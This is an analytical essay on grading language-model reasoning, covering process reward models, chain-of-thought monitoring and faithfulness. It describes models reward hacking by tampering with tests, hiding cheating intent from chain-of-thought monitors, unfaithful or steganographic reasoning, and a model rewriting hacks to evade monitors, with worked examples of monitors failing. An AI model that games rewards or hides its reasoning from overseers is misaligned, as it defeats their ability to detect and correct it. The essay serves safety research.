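In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the average test score of 30 students, of whom 20 scored 80, 8 scored 90 and 2 scored 100. GPT-4 correctly set out the total as 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2. It then incorrectly simplified this to 80 × (20 + 1) + 90 × 8 + 100, which is 20 too low, and answered 83.33 instead of 84. The PRM flagged the simplification. A reader can confirm the error with a few seconds of arithmetic, without knowing how GPT-4 or the PRM works.

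Checking steps doesn't require a known final answer. When a mathematician in the audience asked about proofs, Lightman said the method suited them for this reason. A proof has no final number for a program to check, but people can still examine each line. OpenAI also released its labels, so other researchers can see which steps the labellers accepted and disagree with them.

Lightman and colleagues could have made more of their labelling rules, which also support the claim. A step passed only if its calculations were easy to verify, so labellers were supposed to reject a correct step that skipped too much working. A PRM that has learned this rule should give higher scores to solutions that people can follow. If developers then trained a model on those scores, they would be rewarding it for showing its working, which a reward for final answers doesn't do.

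This supports the claim about legibility, at least as a prediction, but the support doesn't extend to faithfulness. The labellers would reject the "vel vel" trace even though it is faithful, and they would accept a tidy multiplication from a model that had only remembered the answer.

The scores themselves can be wrong, as some of the paper's examples show. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up as they started. GPT-4 counted five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, out of 30 possible outcomes, and answered 1/6. But after Alice's move, Bob has two balls of that colour and can return either one, so there are ten ways and the answer is 1/3. The PRM did not flag this mistake. The error was visible in the written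 solution, but a reviewer who looked only at low-scoring steps would have missed it.

In another example, the researchers call one of GPT-4's justifications "strange" and note that the PRM accepted it, though it flagged a false factorization in the next step. People must therefore still check the PRM as well as train it, and people who can do this become harder to find as the problems get harder. Lightman expected labelling solutions at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad to be expensive and difficult to scale, because few people can judge them.

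## The objection that process supervision rewards the appearance of reasoning

OpenAI's labellers judged the written steps and couldn't know how the model had produced them. This does little harm while researchers use the scores only to choose among finished solutions. But if developers train a model on the scores, they reward it for writing text that graders approve of. The model may then get better at writing such text without reaching its answers the way the text describes.

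### Why approved text may become weaker evidence

The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The grader, whether a person or a reward model, has access to the text and not to the computation behind it.
2. Different computations can produce the same approved text.
3. Training makes high-scoring text more likely, whichever computation produced it.
4. Approved text therefore becomes weaker evidence about the computation.

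The first premise is true of step labels by design. The second holds because a model can remember the answer to 12 × 12 and still write out the multiplication. The third describes how reinforcement learning works. In *STaR*, for instance, the update rule does not depend on how the model arrived at the trace. However, the update changes the same weights that do the computing, so training on approved steps may also improve the computation. On many problems, sound reasoning may be the easiest way to write sound steps.

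Clean steps are weak evidence that a model worked out its answer if it writes them almost as often when it guesses. To take invented numbers, suppose a model works out half of its answers and guesses the rest. It writes clean steps for 80% of the answers it works out and 20% of those it guesses. A reader who sees clean steps can then be 80% confident that the model worked out the answer. If training raises the two rates to 98% and 95%, that confidence falls to 51%, barely above the 50% the reader could have assumed without reading the steps.

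If the same training also taught the model to work out 90% of its answers, the reader could be 90% confident again, but they could be that confident without reading the steps. So the objection could still hold for a model that reasons better than before, because people would learn less by reading its steps. That is a problem for anyone who reads traces to find the rare bad case, though it may not matter to people who only want good solutions.

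### Forum posts in 2022 and 2023

The objection came mainly from forum posts that argued from general principles and reported no experiments on it. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), posted on LessWrong on 5 June 2022, gives the broadest version, in a list of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting very powerful AI to be lethal. He wrote that training a system against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He summed this up as "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

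He listed this point among the difficulties of finding out what happens inside a neural network, so it applies to any detector and isn't specifically about written reasoning. Two other entries in *AGI Ruin* resemble the premises above. One is that developers can train for outward properties they can measure, but have no general way to give a system particular inner properties or to verify them. The other is that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learns perfectly from their feedback also learns the errors. A PRM that did this would give high scores to the kinds of mistake its labellers tend to miss.

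Lanham applied the idea to written reasoning on 3 August 2022. She thought that training a model on human approval of its reasoning might resemble optimizing against an interpretability technique, which could push the model to obscure its reasoning. She was especially wary of steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking text. Still, she didn't rule the method out, and she regarded direct approval or disapproval of a model's reasoning as the main attraction of her plan.

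A commenter on her post considered outcome supervision instead. If developers ever reward correct conclusions, the commenter argued, the model will tend to pack more information into each word than people do, and its language will drift away from theirs. Developers could add a penalty for departing from human language, but the commenter thought this wouldn't necessarily produce authentic human-like reasoning, "just its appearance". A reply suggested checking whether each step depends on earlier ones in the right way, which researchers could test by corrupting part of the reasoning and seeing what changes.

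Byrnes raised a similar worry in 2023 about Karnofsky's approval in advance. If auditors graded an AI on its proposals, he expected it to start by explaining clearly why it proposed each step. He expected the explanations to become more elaborate over time and turn into subtle manipulation, and even into disinformation where auditors couldn't check the facts. He still considered this much less bad than an AI manipulating people into helping it escape. Karnofsky had argued that making proposals look better than they are isn't the sort of habit that leads to catastrophe, and Byrnes was inclined to agree.

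Yudkowsky was writing about detectors of thoughts, Lanham about a risk of her own proposal, and Byrnes about proposed actions. Their argument also applies to step labels for mathematics, which none of them was discussing. In 2023, though, it was a prediction that nobody in this exchange had tested.

### When a penalty changes only the text

An example shows how the prediction could come true. Suppose a model can repair a program honestly or cheat by tampering with its tests. Honest work sometimes fails, and its average reward is 0.4, while cheating receives a reward of 1. The developer then adds a monitor that reads the chain of thought and subtracts 0.7 from the reward if the model admits there that it is cheating.

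Admitted cheating now earns 0.3, less than honest work. But cheating without admitting it still earns 1, so the penalty changes which text earns the most without changing which conduct does. A bigger penalty wouldn't help, because unadmitted cheating would still earn 1 even if the developer subtracted 7 instead of 0.7.

The penalty may still seem to work for a while. Suppose 50% of the model's traces are honest at the start, 49% admit to cheating and 1% cheat without admitting it. Suppose also that each round of training makes each kind of trace more or less common in proportion to its reward.

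| Round | Honest work | Admitted cheating | Unadmitted cheating | Share of cheating the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 98% |
| 1 | 56% | 41% | 3% | 94% |
| 2 | 60% | 33% | 7% | 82% |
| 3 | 58% | 24% | 18% | 57% |
| 5 | 31% | 7% | 61% | 11% |
| 8 | 3% | 0.3% | 97% | 0.3% |

For the first two rounds, honest work becomes more common and the monitor raises fewer alarms. After eight rounds, the model cheats nearly all the time and the monitor catches almost none of the cheating. Without the penalty, cheating would spread faster, reaching 94% of traces by round 3, but the model would still disclose 98% of it.

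The result depends on the 1% of unadmitted cheating at the start. If the model never cheated without admitting it, training would have no such traces to reinforce, and honest work would win by 0.4 to 0.3. The penalty could also succeed if the monitor caught cheating by other means, such as by checking the model's edits to the code. If it caught a share *c* of unadmitted cheating, that conduct would earn

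1 − 0.7 × *c*

on average, which falls below 0.4 once *c* is more than 6/7, or about 86%. With a larger penalty, a lower rate would do. The size of the penalty matters only once the monitor can detect the conduct as well as the admission. Repairing the tests so that cheating earned nothing would be better still, though developers have to know about a loophole before they can close it.

### How much pressure each use applies

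Imitation, selection and reinforcement learning apply very different amounts of pressure to the text.

The objection applies least to imitation, where the model learns to copy solutions that people wrote. No grader scores the model's own attempts, so training doesn't reward text that a grader mistakenly approves. A copied style can still mislead. Zelikman and colleagues, for example, trained a model on justifications written with the correct answer as a hint, which teaches the model to present post-hoc reasoning as ordinary reasoning. Human-written solutions have a milder version of this problem, because people usually leave out the false starts and guesses they made along the way.

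Selection does search for high-scoring text, but only among traces the model has already written. A reward model that picks the best of *N* samples can make any particular trace at most *N* times as likely to be the one a reader gets. The usual measure of the overall shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more likely the chosen traces have become. For the best of *N*, it is at most

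log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N* nats

where a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. The first term is what the divergence would be if every chosen trace had become *N* times as likely. The second corrects for the fact that only the traces with the very highest scores gain that much. For the 1,860 solutions that OpenAI sampled per problem in 2023, the limit is about 6.5 nats.

Suppose the PRM always ranks a certain kind of misleading trace first, but the model writes that kind only once in a million attempts. With 1,860 samples per problem, the reader would get such a trace at most once in about 540 problems. Ranking the samples doesn't change the model, and anyone who distrusts the chosen solution can read the other 1,859.

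Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit because each round starts from the model that the last one produced. If a training loop keeps the best of 96 traces each time, a kind of trace can become up to 96 times as common in the first round and up to 96 times as common again in the next. After three rounds it can be up to about 885,000 times as common, which is enough in principle for the one-in-a-million trace to become most of what the model writes. Actual training usually changes a model much less than this, and developers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. But longer training makes it more likely that a rare flaw in the grader will affect the model.

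The objection is therefore weak against the experiment in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which used its reward model only to select among solutions. It is stronger against the benefit OpenAI announced, reasoning "endorsed by humans", because a grader can endorse reasoning without knowing how the model reached its answer.

All three uses put direct pressure on the reasoning, because the score or the example to copy applies to its text. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that a monitor can also affect the reasoning indirectly when it grades only what comes afterward.

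### OpenAI's penalty for "bad thoughts"

In March 2025, almost three years after Yudkowsky's list, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* described an experiment much like the cheating example, in which researchers penalized a model for its chain of thought. It was a reasoning model of the same class as the company's o1 and o3-mini, trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before acting. It received partly written programs and had to make all their tests pass, alternating between reasoning and actions such as opening or editing files.

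The researchers first tested whether a model's chain of thought helped to catch it cheating. They prompted another language model, GPT-4o, to act as a monitor, and it caught far more cheating when it was given the chain of thought along with the model's actions than when it was given the actions alone. During training, the monitored model found two ways to cheat that worked in nearly all of its tasks, and the researchers stopped each by fixing the bug that allowed it.

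They then turned the monitor into part of the reward. Whenever the chain of thought triggered it, the model received a lower reward. For this experiment the monitor read only the chain of thought and not the model's actions. The researchers compared the resulting model with one that they trained without the penalty, and found three differences:

- The penalized model completed more tasks without cheating.
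- It still learned to cheat, but did so less often than the other model.
- The monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained.

This penalty improved the model's conduct, whereas the one in the cheating example had no lasting benefit. OpenAI also found that the model became slightly better at the tasks. But the penalty removed most of the monitor's value for detecting the cheating that remained. Some of the pressure led to better behaviour and some to behaviour that was harder to detect, which is close to what Yudkowsky had predicted.

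OpenAI describes the model as having learned to hide its intent, but the same result can occur even if the model doesn't want to deceive anyone. The monitor lowers the reward for the cheating traces it catches, so training makes the ones it misses more common, as in the table above. The effect on a person relying on the monitor is the same either way.

The experiment's design made cheating easier to hide than it needs to be. A monitor that also had the model's actions would have caught some of the cheating, and the researchers say their example of hidden cheating was possible only because the monitor had no access to them. They left actions out deliberately to study the effect of supervising the chain of thought alone. In ordinary use, developers could monitor both. This would help most where the cheating is obvious from an edit, and much less where someone would have to find one planted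 bug in 10,000 lines of new code. The chain of thought is most valuable in the second case, so training against it would also do the most harm there.

### Grading correctness and grading intent

A penalty for bad thoughts is feedback on reasoning, but it differs from the step labels that DeepMind and OpenAI used for mathematics. The 2025 result therefore doesn't show that training on step labels would make a model hide anything.

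The most important difference is what a model can gain by leaving something out. If the monitor penalizes an admission of cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by not writing the admission. In mathematics, an omitted step leaves a gap, and a labeller who follows OpenAI's rules should reject a solution that skips too much working. To get a high score, the model has to write steps that pass a check against the problem. On a new and difficult problem, doing this may not be much easier than solving it.

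That argument assumes a grader who can tell valid steps from plausible ones. In training, the grader is usually a PRM, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable if the PRM rewards plausible steps. It gives the reward for step *t* as

*r*ₜ = log *q*(step *t* is correct | problem, steps 1 to *t*)

where *q* is the PRM's estimate. Adding up these rewards is the same as taking the logarithm of the product that Lightman and colleagues used to rank solutions.

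In the bakery problem, suppose the PRM gives the false step 72 − 20 = 42 a probability of 0.10, for a reward of about −2.30. A correct step with a probability of 0.97 would receive −0.03. If the model leaves the subtraction wrong but finds wording that raises the step's probability to 0.60, its reward rises to −0.51. That increase is almost four-fifths of the increase it would have received for correcting the step.

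The formula can also reward a model for showing less of its working. Each reward is zero or negative, so four correct steps scored 0.97 each total −0.12. If the model combines them into one step and the PRM scores it 0.95, the total is −0.05. OpenAI's rule that calculations must be easy to verify should discourage this, but only if the PRM has learned the rule and still applies it to the kind of text the model produces during training.

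*Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that models trained on PRM feedback reached nearly perfect step scores while their accuracy stagnated. The researchers attributed 43% of the gain in reward to style, and since the models weren't getting more answers right, the rest didn't reflect much useful improvement either. They conclude that current PRMs work mainly as "fluency detectors". They studied two PRMs, so others may do better, but the result is direct evidence that training can raise step scores without making reasoning more reliable.

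This evidence is about soundness and leaves faithfulness open. A careful reader can still find a false step that fools a PRM, and wrong final answers will expose many such solutions. The objection also predicts solutions whose steps are correct but had nothing to do with how the model got its answer. Even an expert could not detect this by reading the solution, and neither experiment tested for it in mathematics.

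A student who learns mathematics from a model's solution loses nothing if the steps are correct but the model found the answer another way. The difference becomes serious when people use the steps to decide whether to trust a system that acts on its own. In that setting, step labels also start to resemble the penalty for bad thoughts. Suppose a model that runs a company's purchasing writes "open an account with a new supplier". This may be a good step or the start of a fraud, depending on a purpose the model hasn't written down. A labeller who rejects every step that states a bad purpose teaches the model that the same step is acceptable when the purpose is left unstated.

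OpenAI's 2025 result is therefore weak evidence about training on algebra steps. It is more relevant to the "aligned chain-of-thought" that OpenAI hoped for in 2023, at least where the reasoning is about plans and actions.

### Steps that the answer depends on

One reply to the objection is that a model can't easily fake text it needs. If the model uses its written steps as working memory, as Korbak and colleagues argue it must on long enough tasks, then replacing them with better-looking text would lead to more wrong answers, which a reward that also depends on the answer would penalize. The reply is strongest for hard problems. On easy questions, where Lanham and colleagues found that their model mostly ignored its reasoning, a model could write steps just to look good without becoming less accurate.

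The reply applies better to the working than to the commentary around it. A model multiplying large numbers may need to write down the partial results, but it can change a test without first writing that it is about to cheat. Tampering with a test can take a line or two of code, which a capable model could probably produce with little reasoning, so hiding may have been easy in OpenAI's experiment. If a model had to plan a long and complicated deception, more of the relevant reasoning would be in the working, where it would be harder to remove.

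People may also misread the text even when the model needs it. A model could hide its calculations in words that look harmless, which was Lanham's worry about steganography. Step labels give some protection because labellers reject steps that make no sense, but labellers can't reject a second meaning they don't notice.

Researchers can check some of this after training. In a July 2023 LessWrong comment, Lanham, posting as tamera, wrote that people should measure whether a chain of thought is faithful rather than trust it blindly. If it is measurably unfaithful on some task, they shouldn't rely on it for oversight there, and they can find this out before they decide to trust the model.

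A natural test would be to truncate the model's reasoning and insert mistakes into it, before and after training on step scores, and measure how much its answers change. If the answers depended much less on the reasoning text after training, while the step scores rose, the training would probably have improved the presentation more than the reasoning. The test would have to use problems that the model still couldn't answer without written reasoning after training. Anthropic's 2023 tests didn't make this comparison.

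### Light and narrow pressure

Even direct pressure on the chain of thought may be harmless in small amounts. OpenAI found that light pressure could make models more capable and better behaved, although it advised against strong pressure. If a developer had stopped after two rounds in the cheating example, the model would have worked honestly 60% of the time, up from 50%, and the monitor would still have caught 82% of the cheating.

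It is hard to know when to stop, because a falling number of alarms can mean that the model cheats less or that the monitor misses more. In the example, both happen from the first round. To tell them apart, the developer needs another way to find cheating, such as carefully inspecting a sample of the model's work, whether or not the monitor flagged it. OpenAI also says that it will be hard to measure in practice when a model begins to hide its intent. If developers had an easy and reliable way to find the hidden cases, they could use it in place of the monitor.

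Limiting what a penalty targets may be safer than making the penalty weaker. If a developer penalizes only words with no clear meaning, such as "vel vel", the model can make its text legible by naming the days it is counting. It gains nothing by leaving out the count if it needs the count to get the answer. But a model can completely avoid a penalty for mentioning deception by not mentioning it. Rewards for verifiable arithmetic are more like the penalty for unclear words, provided that the grader checks the arithmetic. As graders start to judge motives and good intentions, it increasingly becomes easiest for the model to satisfy them by writing less about those things.

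## What happens to reasoning that is left ungraded

Some researchers have reversed OpenAI's 2023 recommendation because of the danger of training on a monitor's scores. They want developers to reward a model only for its results, and to read its chain of thought for warning signs without grading it. Critics in 2022 had accused outcome supervision of encouraging unsound reasoning, but these researchers see it as a way to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring. This works only if ungraded reasoning stays readable, still reflects what the model is doing, and isn't under pressure from some other part of training.

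### Reading without rewarding

After its experiment with penalizing "bad thoughts", OpenAI advised developers in March 2025 not to put strong optimization pressure on the chains of thought of their most capable reasoning models. This advice can be hard to follow in a product, because unrestricted reasoning may contain things a company doesn't want its users to see. OpenAI suggested having a second model summarize or clean up the reasoning for users, which leaves the original unchanged for the monitor.

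Korbak and colleagues explained later that year why ungraded reasoning might be informative. When a prompt asks an ordinary language model to write out its steps, those steps are output like any other, and training has pushed all of the model's output towards looking helpful and harmless. When a reasoning model is trained only on outcomes, by contrast, only the final answer is scored, and training changes the chain of thought only through its contribution to that answer. In this respect, the chain of thought is like the model's activations, and it can contain things that training would penalize in the answer.

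If training discourages a coding assistant from telling users that it skipped a test, the sentence "I'll skip this test" becomes less common in its replies. Training doesn't penalize the same sentence in the assistant's ungraded reasoning, where writing it may help the model keep track of what it is doing.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, similarly recommends in an issue brief that, all else equal, developers avoid training chains of thought to "look nice". It also declines to recommend publishing them, because that would give companies a reason to sanitize the text. Korbak and colleagues had the same concern but also saw that users with access to the reasoning could report problems, so they made no recommendation either way.

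Neither document rules out process supervision. The Forum acknowledges that process supervision may improve safety but may also require training the chain of thought, and that future research might show developers should use it even if monitoring suffers. Korbak and colleagues would consider using it if it made a model much better aligned and only slightly harder to monitor. They add that a firm commitment to protect the chain of thought in its present form could hinder better safety methods.

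Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks and the monitor misses 20% of those cases, so misbehaviour goes unnoticed in 2 tasks in 1,000. If process supervision cuts misbehaviour to 0.1% of tasks but the monitor then misses 60% of it, unnoticed cases fall to 0.6 in 1,000, and the trade is worth making. If misbehaviour falls only to 0.5% and the monitor still misses 60%, unnoticed cases rise to 3 in 1,000. Developers would find it hard to tell these outcomes apart, because they partly rely on the monitor to estimate how often the model misbehaves.

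### DeepSeek's reasons for rewarding answers

Outcome rewards had already become the usual way to train reasoning models, for reasons that had little to do with monitoring. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave its reasons in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes two models. The first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without copying human-written solutions.

For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions. A program checked the final answer, or ran the code against tests, and also checked that the reasoning stood between the right markers. Training then compared each solution with the other 15:

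advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and all 16 are correctly formatted, each solution with a right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. The advantage applies to the whole trace, so the bakery solution, whose two mistakes cancel out, would get the same +1.73 as a flawless one.

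Training with this method raised the share of 2024 AIME problems that R1-Zero solved in a single attempt from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's traces also became longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common, although nobody had given it examples of checking its own work.

DeepSeek's researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what a model could discover, so they left the reasoning unconstrained. They also avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether trained on outcomes or on steps, because they had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training, where the model being trained finds ways to score well without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Retraining the reward model would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

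They had tried process reward models early on and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises their reasons: a single step is hard to define in general reasoning, the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge, and a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

The first two reasons are specific to grading steps, and both are less of a problem in mathematics than elsewhere. Reward hacking is a problem for ORMs too, so DeepSeek was largely choosing between a learned score and a program's check. The R1 team's documented example of hacking involved a different kind of reward model, one that predicted how helpful people would find a reply. Its scores kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming problems. "Inevitably" is therefore a strong word for this evidence, though anyone with a reliable program to check answers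 had little reason to risk reward hacking.

### Drift from human language

The worry that such training would make reasoning unreadable predates these models. The commenter who raised it under Lanham's post in August 2022 called the problem "semantic drift" away from human language. Unlike human writing, which is meant for others to understand, a model's reasoning has to be useful only to the model. It could come to express things people rarely put into words, such as the many loose correlations language models learn from their training data. The "vel vel" trace is an extreme case of this drift.

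Rewarding right answers allows a model's reasoning to drift away from human language but doesn't require it to. The model starts out using human language, and training can reinforce something different only after the model happens to produce it. Korbak and colleagues consider drift a bigger risk if companies use much more computing power for outcome-based training. Earlier language models were shaped almost entirely by text that people had written or rated, but outcome rewards don't depend on such text.

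R1-Zero's reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. Mixing languages is mild drift, since a reader who knows both can still follow the reasoning. But it shows that a model can get much better at mathematics while its reasoning gets harder for people to read.

For the second model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added a reward for consistent language:

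language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

A chain of thought with 850 English words and 150 Chinese ones would receive a reward of 0.85 when the target language is English. DeepSeek tested this reward on a smaller model with seven billion parameters. Language consistency declined steadily during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward did about as well in mathematics but slightly worse in coding. DeepSeek accepted this decline because people prefer reasoning they can read.

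This formula puts direct but narrow pressure on the chain of thought. It only counts words, so a model can't raise its score by leaving out a plan to cheat, and a string of random English words can score as well as a clear English sentence.

R1's reasoning was under other direct pressure too:

| Stage | What shaped the written reasoning |
|---|---|
| R1-Zero's training | A check that the reasoning stood between the right markers |
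| R1's first examples | Imitation of thousands of conversational traces |
| R1's first reinforcement learning | The reward for consistent language |
| R1's second set of examples | Filters that removed mixed languages, long paragraphs and blocks of code |
| R1's second reinforcement learning | The language reward, and a safety reward model that read the reasoning as well as the reply |

The first examples R1 learned from included some of R1-Zero's own traces, which, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), human annotators had corrected. DeepSeek's helpfulness model scored only R1's final summary, not its reasoning, but much of R1's readability still came from people choosing and correcting its training examples. R1-Zero is the better example of reasoning that nobody graded, and its reasoning was harder to read than R1's.

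### How illegible the reasoning gets

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* compares 14 models. R1, R1-Zero and another reasoning model, QwQ, often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and stray foreign characters, then gave a coherent final answer. Anthropic's Claude models were more legible. The model that R1 and R1-Zero started from almost never produced illegible text, so the paper identifies reinforcement learning as the likely cause. The beginning of a chain of thought was usually clear, and later parts were much more likely to be illegible.

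Illegible text is a bigger problem for monitoring if the model needs it. When a model received only the legible parts of its chain of thought, its accuracy dropped sharply, and reasoning was less legible on harder questions. Both results suggest that the illegible text helped the model answer. But across many answers to the same question, there was no real correlation between illegibility and performance. The author concludes that reinforcement learning probably does produce meaningful illegible reasoning, but that it may be no more effective than legible reasoning.

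He also considers less worrying explanations. Training may have been unstable and left the model prone to bursts of noise, or it may have reinforced text that happened to accompany right answers without being part of the reasoning. The drop in accuracy doesn't fully rule these out, because a chain of thought with pieces missing is unlike anything the model has written before, and that alone might make it less accurate.

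The results for R1 may also depend on which company hosts the model. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, another researcher repeated the R1 experiment with the same code, changing only the hosting company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. In the original experiment 29.4% of traces scored above 7, while in the repeat none scored above 5. As far as the researcher could tell, both companies stored the model's weights at the same reduced precision. A commenter on the note also reported trouble reproducing the original result. R1 may therefore be considerably more legible than the first measurement suggested, though the repeat didn't cover the other models.

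Training settings also affect legibility. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* reports experiments that trained small models derived from R1 on mathematics under varied settings. Several versions reached high accuracy while writing nonsensical tokens in their reasoning, especially with more random sampling. This can happen without anyone grading the reasoning, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed it.

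Evidence from a more recent model is more encouraging. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports replacing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, so in that domain it wasn't relying on meanings that a paraphrase would destroy. The test resembles the one Lanham's group ran in 2023 on a far less capable model. The new result is some evidence that a model can become very good at reasoning without developing a private language, at least when its training also includes plenty of human text.

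### Readable reasoning that leaves things out

Legible reasoning can still leave out what determined the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models a version of the planted-hint test. They added hints pointing to wrong answers in multiple-choice questions, according to *Reasoning for No Reason*, an account of the study. The hints swayed the models, but the models frequently did not mention them in their chains of thought.

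Chen and colleagues also found that outcome training at first increased how often the model mentioned the hints it used, but the gain levelled off while most uses still went unmentioned. The early gain makes sense if training teaches a model to rely more on its written steps, since more of what affects its answer is then written down. But a hint doesn't need working out, so a model can copy the suggested answer without writing anything about it and get the same reward for the answer.

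Rewarding answers didn't make the reasoning less faithful, though critics of outcome training might have expected it to. But the result gives little reason to think that more of the same training would eventually produce a full account.

The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports that models asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X sometimes answered yes to both or no to both. They did so systematically and gave a plausible argument each time, so something other than the argument was deciding the answer. A reader who saw only one of the two traces could not discover this.

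Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University who also works for Anthropic, doubts that reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful chains of thought. "I would say the chances are not very high," he told Quanta Magazine for *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026).

In its conclusion about Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning text gives a complete and accurate picture of how the model reasons. It makes the weaker claim that if the text doesn't legibly discuss a topic, the model probably isn't doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it. Reasoning that doesn't appear in the text would have to fit into the computation behind a single token, which limits how complicated it can be.

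Mythos Preview can benefit to a limited extent from meaningless filler, such as "1 2 3" repeated in place of its reasoning. Rows of dots did not help the model that Lanham's group tested in 2023, so newer models seem to have gained some ability to use the extra computation that filler allows. Anthropic considers this much weaker than ordinary reasoning, because the hidden work has to run almost entirely in parallel. A model could use it to consider several things at once, but not to build a long argument in which each step depends on the one before.

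Incomplete reasoning may be good enough for monitoring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale then used for leading models did not appear to reduce monitorability by much overall, and that models that thought for longer tended to be easier to monitor. But on some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning, their chains of thought became shorter during training and monitorability dropped.

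The same researchers found that developers can recover some monitorability by using a smaller model and letting it think for longer. It can match a large model that thinks briefly, but it uses more computing power to get the same result, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Developers who wanted monitorable reasoning would have to pay for that extra computing power every time they used the model.

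### Pressure from outside the chain of thought

Keeping graders away from the reasoning removes the direct pressure on it. Korbak and colleagues list several ways in which indirect pressure might remain:

- People who rate a model's answers may be able to read its reasoning too. Their ratings then reflect both, and a reward model trained on those ratings passes this on even if it reads only answers.
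- Developers may use a monitor to find loopholes in their training tasks and then fix them. Over many training runs, the loopholes that survive are the ones models exploited without writing about it.
- Training the final answer to look good may change the reasoning as well, because the same network writes both.

After its experiment with "bad thoughts", OpenAI proposed training only against monitors that read a model's output and cannot see its reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, shows two ways in which models trained like this can still learn to hide bad behaviour from a reader of the chain of thought.

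Training that rewards safe-looking outputs may also make ungraded reasoning look safe, in two ways. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalize and write safe-looking text everywhere, including in its reasoning. Second, the model's output depends on the reasoning it wrote earlier, so safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking output more likely. When the output earns a high reward, training reinforces the reasoning that led to it.

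As an invented example of the second mechanism, suppose a model cheats on every task, earning a reward of 1 each time, and then writes the user a summary. A monitor reads only the summary and cancels the reward if the summary mentions cheating. Summaries mention cheating 60% of the time when the reasoning openly discussed it, and 20% of the time when it didn't. The average reward is then 0.4 when the reasoning discusses cheating and 0.8 when it doesn't, even though the monitor never reads the reasoning.

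If each round of training makes a kind of trace more or less common in proportion to its reward, the odds of silent reasoning double every round. Its share rises from 10% of traces to 47% after three rounds and 78% after five, while the model still cheats every time.

This example also suggests letting the summary's score change only how the model writes summaries. Both kinds of reasoning would then get the same feedback, and silent reasoning would stay at 10%. The model could still generalize from its summaries to its reasoning, since the same weights produce both. Using separate models for the reasoning and the output would address that problem more directly.

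The paper introduces two mitigations, one for each mechanism. Compared with regular training, they achieve a Pareto improvement in monitorability and task performance, meaning that developers can get more of one without losing any of the other. This matters because competing companies would be reluctant to adopt a mitigation that made their models noticeably worse. The results also mean that "don't grade the chain of thought" is incomplete advice, since developers have to control both what the grader reads and where the reward for an output goes.

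Fixing loopholes is harder to separate from training, because a developer who finds a broken task can hardly leave it in. Anthropic says its monitors' findings influence training indirectly, which it tries to limit by treating the monitors like a final exam. When a monitor reveals a problem, researchers build a separate, simpler test for that problem and use it to develop the fix. The training data for the fix comes from a third source, and nobody trains against the monitor itself.

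Anthropic also tested what would happen if a model could practise against its monitors. It asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of reward hacking that monitoring reliably caught, so that the hacks would be harder to detect. When the model had one attempt at each transcript, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but every hack was still caught often enough to count as a severe issue. When it had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. No training took place, so this measures only what a model can do with a little feedback. Actual training could involve far more attempts.

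### Graders that saw the reasoning by mistake

Companies that intended to leave reasoning ungraded did not always do so. Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected episodes involved only office work, the use of a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Separately, Mythos Preview was trained to imitate transcripts from earlier models, and Anthropic had chosen some of these transcripts using filters with access to the chain of thought.

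Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In a LessWrong discussion, one commenter argued that it should have had no effect, because the score from a program that checks whether an office task is finished wouldn't depend on what the model was thinking. But Anthropic says that the code sometimes included preference models, which score how good a response seems, and that the error would have applied some supervision to the reasoning. A preference model might well give a lower score to a trace that contains an explicit plan to cheat.

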